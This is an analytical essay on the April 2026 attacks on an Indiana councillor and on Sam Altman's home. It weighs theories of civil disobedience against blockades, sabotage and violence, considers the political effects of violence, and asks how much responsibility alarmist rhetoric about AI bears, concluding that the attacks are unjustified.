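In early April 2026 Ron Gibson, a councillor in Indiana, woke to 13 gunshots and found a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" on his doorstep. He had recently approved a data centre in his district. According to *AI populism's warning shots*, he had told a planning meeting that it should create 300 jobs over three years, and the audience had kept booing. Booing a councillor is ordinary local politics, but whoever fired the shots was trying to frighten an elected official out of a decision that residents could challenge at a hearing or at the next election.

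### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. An FBI agent's sworn statement says that Moreno-Gama struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside (Villalobos, 2026, *Criminal Complaint*).

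The statement also describes a document that officers found on him. Its author wrote of having killed or tried to kill Altman, encouraged others to commit similar crimes, and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. One part discussed "our impending extinction".

Moreno-Gama faces two counts of attempted murder and one count of attempted arson in state court, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in May, Newsday reported. The first federal charges carry up to 20 years in prison for attempting to destroy property and up to 10 for possessing an unregistered weapon, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Prosecutors said they would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed he wanted to change public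 policy or coerce officials.

His lawyers dispute the most serious charge. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), his public defender calls the case "a property crime at best". By July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

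The FBI called the attack planned and targeted. This doesn't contradict the defence, since a person with psychosis can still make plans. But if the defence is right about the illness, the document is a poor guide to how a healthy person with the same opinions about AI would behave.

Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over gunfire near Altman's home. *AI populism's warning shots*, which Jasmine Sun wrote the next day, described the gunfire as a second attack on him, but that now looks wrong. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the gunfire had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated his home was the target. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* says officers booked the pair for negligent discharge of a firearm, a charge that doesn't require an intended victim.

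### When breaking the law can be justified

Most discussions of civil disobedience start with the American philosopher John Rawls, who defines it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually aimed at changing a law or government policy. People who practise it act openly and accept the legal consequences, which helps convince others that they are sincere and still respect the legal system. They may break a law they have no objection to, such as a ban on trespass, to protest something else.

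Rawls thought civil disobedience could be justified in a nearly just democracy on three conditions:

- The protest concerns a clear and substantial injustice, such as denying a minority the vote.
- The protesters have already made sincere appeals through normal political channels, and these have failed.
- If every group with an equally good case did the same, respect for the law would not break down.

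Candice Delmas, a philosopher at Northeastern University, thinks these limits are too narrow. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she defends some "uncivil" disobedience, which may be secret, offensive or even forceful. People who helped slaves escape in the United States broke the law covertly and tried to avoid punishment. Rawls's definition excludes what they did, yet few people today would call it wrong. Delmas still expects people who break the law to take account of others' basic interests, including life and bodily safety, and to do no more harm than necessary.

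A drawback of her view is that the more freedom a theory gives someone to act in secret, the more it matters that the person is right. Escaping slaves faced a wrong that was happening openly, whereas people disagree about whether AI will ever threaten humanity.

### Blockade, sabotage and attacks on people

Kaufmyn's blockade fits Rawls's definition of civil disobedience well because she acted openly, hurt nobody and accepted punishment. The clearest objection to her method is that a chained door could trap people in a fire. A sit-in without a chain would avoid that risk.

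It is less clear whether her blockade meets his conditions. A contested risk of extinction is a less obvious injustice than a law that denies people the vote. Stop AI's supporters could answer that exposing everyone to a risk of death without their consent is a serious wrong, even when nobody can calculate the risk. They can also say that normal politics offers them little, since no ballot measure lets a town stop a company from training a model. But legislatures have been passing AI safety laws, so the political channels are open, though slow. Stop AI itself has begun to demonstrate outside City Hall, and Kaufmyn hopes to win over the city's supervisors.

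Her planned legal defence is in tension with this justification. A blockade that lasts until police cut a chain can't prevent the building of superintelligence, so it makes sense as a way of addressing the public. That is closer to Rawls's view of civil disobedience as a form of political speech. The necessity defence, however, requires a crime that had some real prospect of averting the harm.

The Luddites had a stronger claim than today's opponents of data centres that lawful methods had failed. Parliament had repealed the laws that protected them, unions were illegal and they had no vote. A resident who opposes a data centre in 2026 can speak at a hearing, sue, collect signatures and vote, and many have won that way. The acid attack in Amsterdam is therefore hard to defend even on Delmas's looser conditions, because it risked injuring people who had no part in deciding to build the data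 centre, when less harmful methods were available.

Destroying property also differs from blocking a door because protesters can't undo the damage and often want to hide who did it. Secrecy removes one of the few checks on a mistaken protester, the prospect of having to defend the act in court.

The attacks on the homes of Gibson and Altman do not meet the standards of either theory. A gunman who leaves an anonymous note is not trying to persuade anyone, and people can oppose a rezoning without shooting at a house. Even justified anger about AI does not excuse the attacks, because an emotion can be fitting without justifying every act it prompts.

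Being sure that AI will kill everyone does not justify killing an executive to save billions of people, because the executive's death would not stop OpenAI, let alone its competitors. If private certainty about mass death did justify killing, it would do so for both sides. Someone who agreed with Marc Andreessen that slowing AI is a form of murder would also be justified in attacking members of PauseAI.

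### Whether violence by a few discredits the rest

The firebombing of a chief executive's home is not evidence of whether AI takes jobs or whether a town has enough water. It also doesn't reduce the right of a resident who objects peacefully to a hearing. Holding that resident responsible for the attack would be like blaming every opponent of abortion for the murder of a doctor.

Violence can still hurt a cause politically. In a 2020 study of Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s, the political scientist Omar Wasow found that nonviolent protests moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while protests where demonstrators used violence moved them towards the Republicans. Nonviolent disruption can help a cause. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that people became more supportive of a moderate group when another group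 in the same movement used radical tactics, apparently because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison.

The attacks of April 2026 don't seem to have hurt opponents of data centres much. Seven months later, voters sided with them in 40 of 41 contests, though the campaigns might have done even better without the attacks. Groups that warn of extinction are more exposed to this kind of damage, because the suspect in the Altman case wrote about the same risk and, according to Sun, had joined a PauseAI chat server.

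A group can act when one of its members may turn violent. In late 2025 Stop AI expelled one of its co-founders after an alleged assault. When he disappeared, the group warned OpenAI and the police that he might be dangerous, and no attack followed.

Officials can also blur the difference between a blockade and an attack. After Kaufmyn's conviction, the San Francisco District Attorney praised the jury for rejecting the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end", a description that would fit a firebombing better than a sit-in. When Todd Blanche, the acting US attorney general, announced the charges in the Altman case, he said that violence could not become the normal way to express disagreement about technology, which leaves room for nonviolent opposition.

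### Whether heated rhetoric bears any responsibility

After the firebombing, Altman published a blog post calling on people to tone down their rhetoric against AI, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026). The New Yorker had just published a critical profile of him.

Most prominent people in AI safety, including some of Altman's harshest critics, condemned the attack. Sun reports a different mood on Instagram, and compares it to the sympathy many disillusioned young people felt for the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. She doesn't blame safety campaigners or critical journalists for the violence, but thinks they should expect some violence to result from what they say, especially when their language is more inflammatory.

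In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that newspapers should be free to say that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities could punish someone who said it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. American law makes roughly the same distinction. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish a call for lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed.

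By that standard, a warning that AI could cause human extinction is clearly lawful. It would also be wrong to ask people to keep quiet about a danger they believe is real because an unstable listener might react violently. If the warning is true, silence could lead to far more deaths than that violence would.

Speakers still have some moral responsibility for their wording. At a Stop AI press conference, the AI researcher David Krueger said AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads" and urged people to take direct, nonviolent action. A listener who takes the metaphor literally might conclude that it calls for self-defence. Krueger's explicit call for nonviolence makes that reading less likely, but he could have described the same risk without that metaphor.

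Altman's request also applies to his own industry. One of Kaufmyn's stated reasons for blocking OpenAI's doors was Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us".
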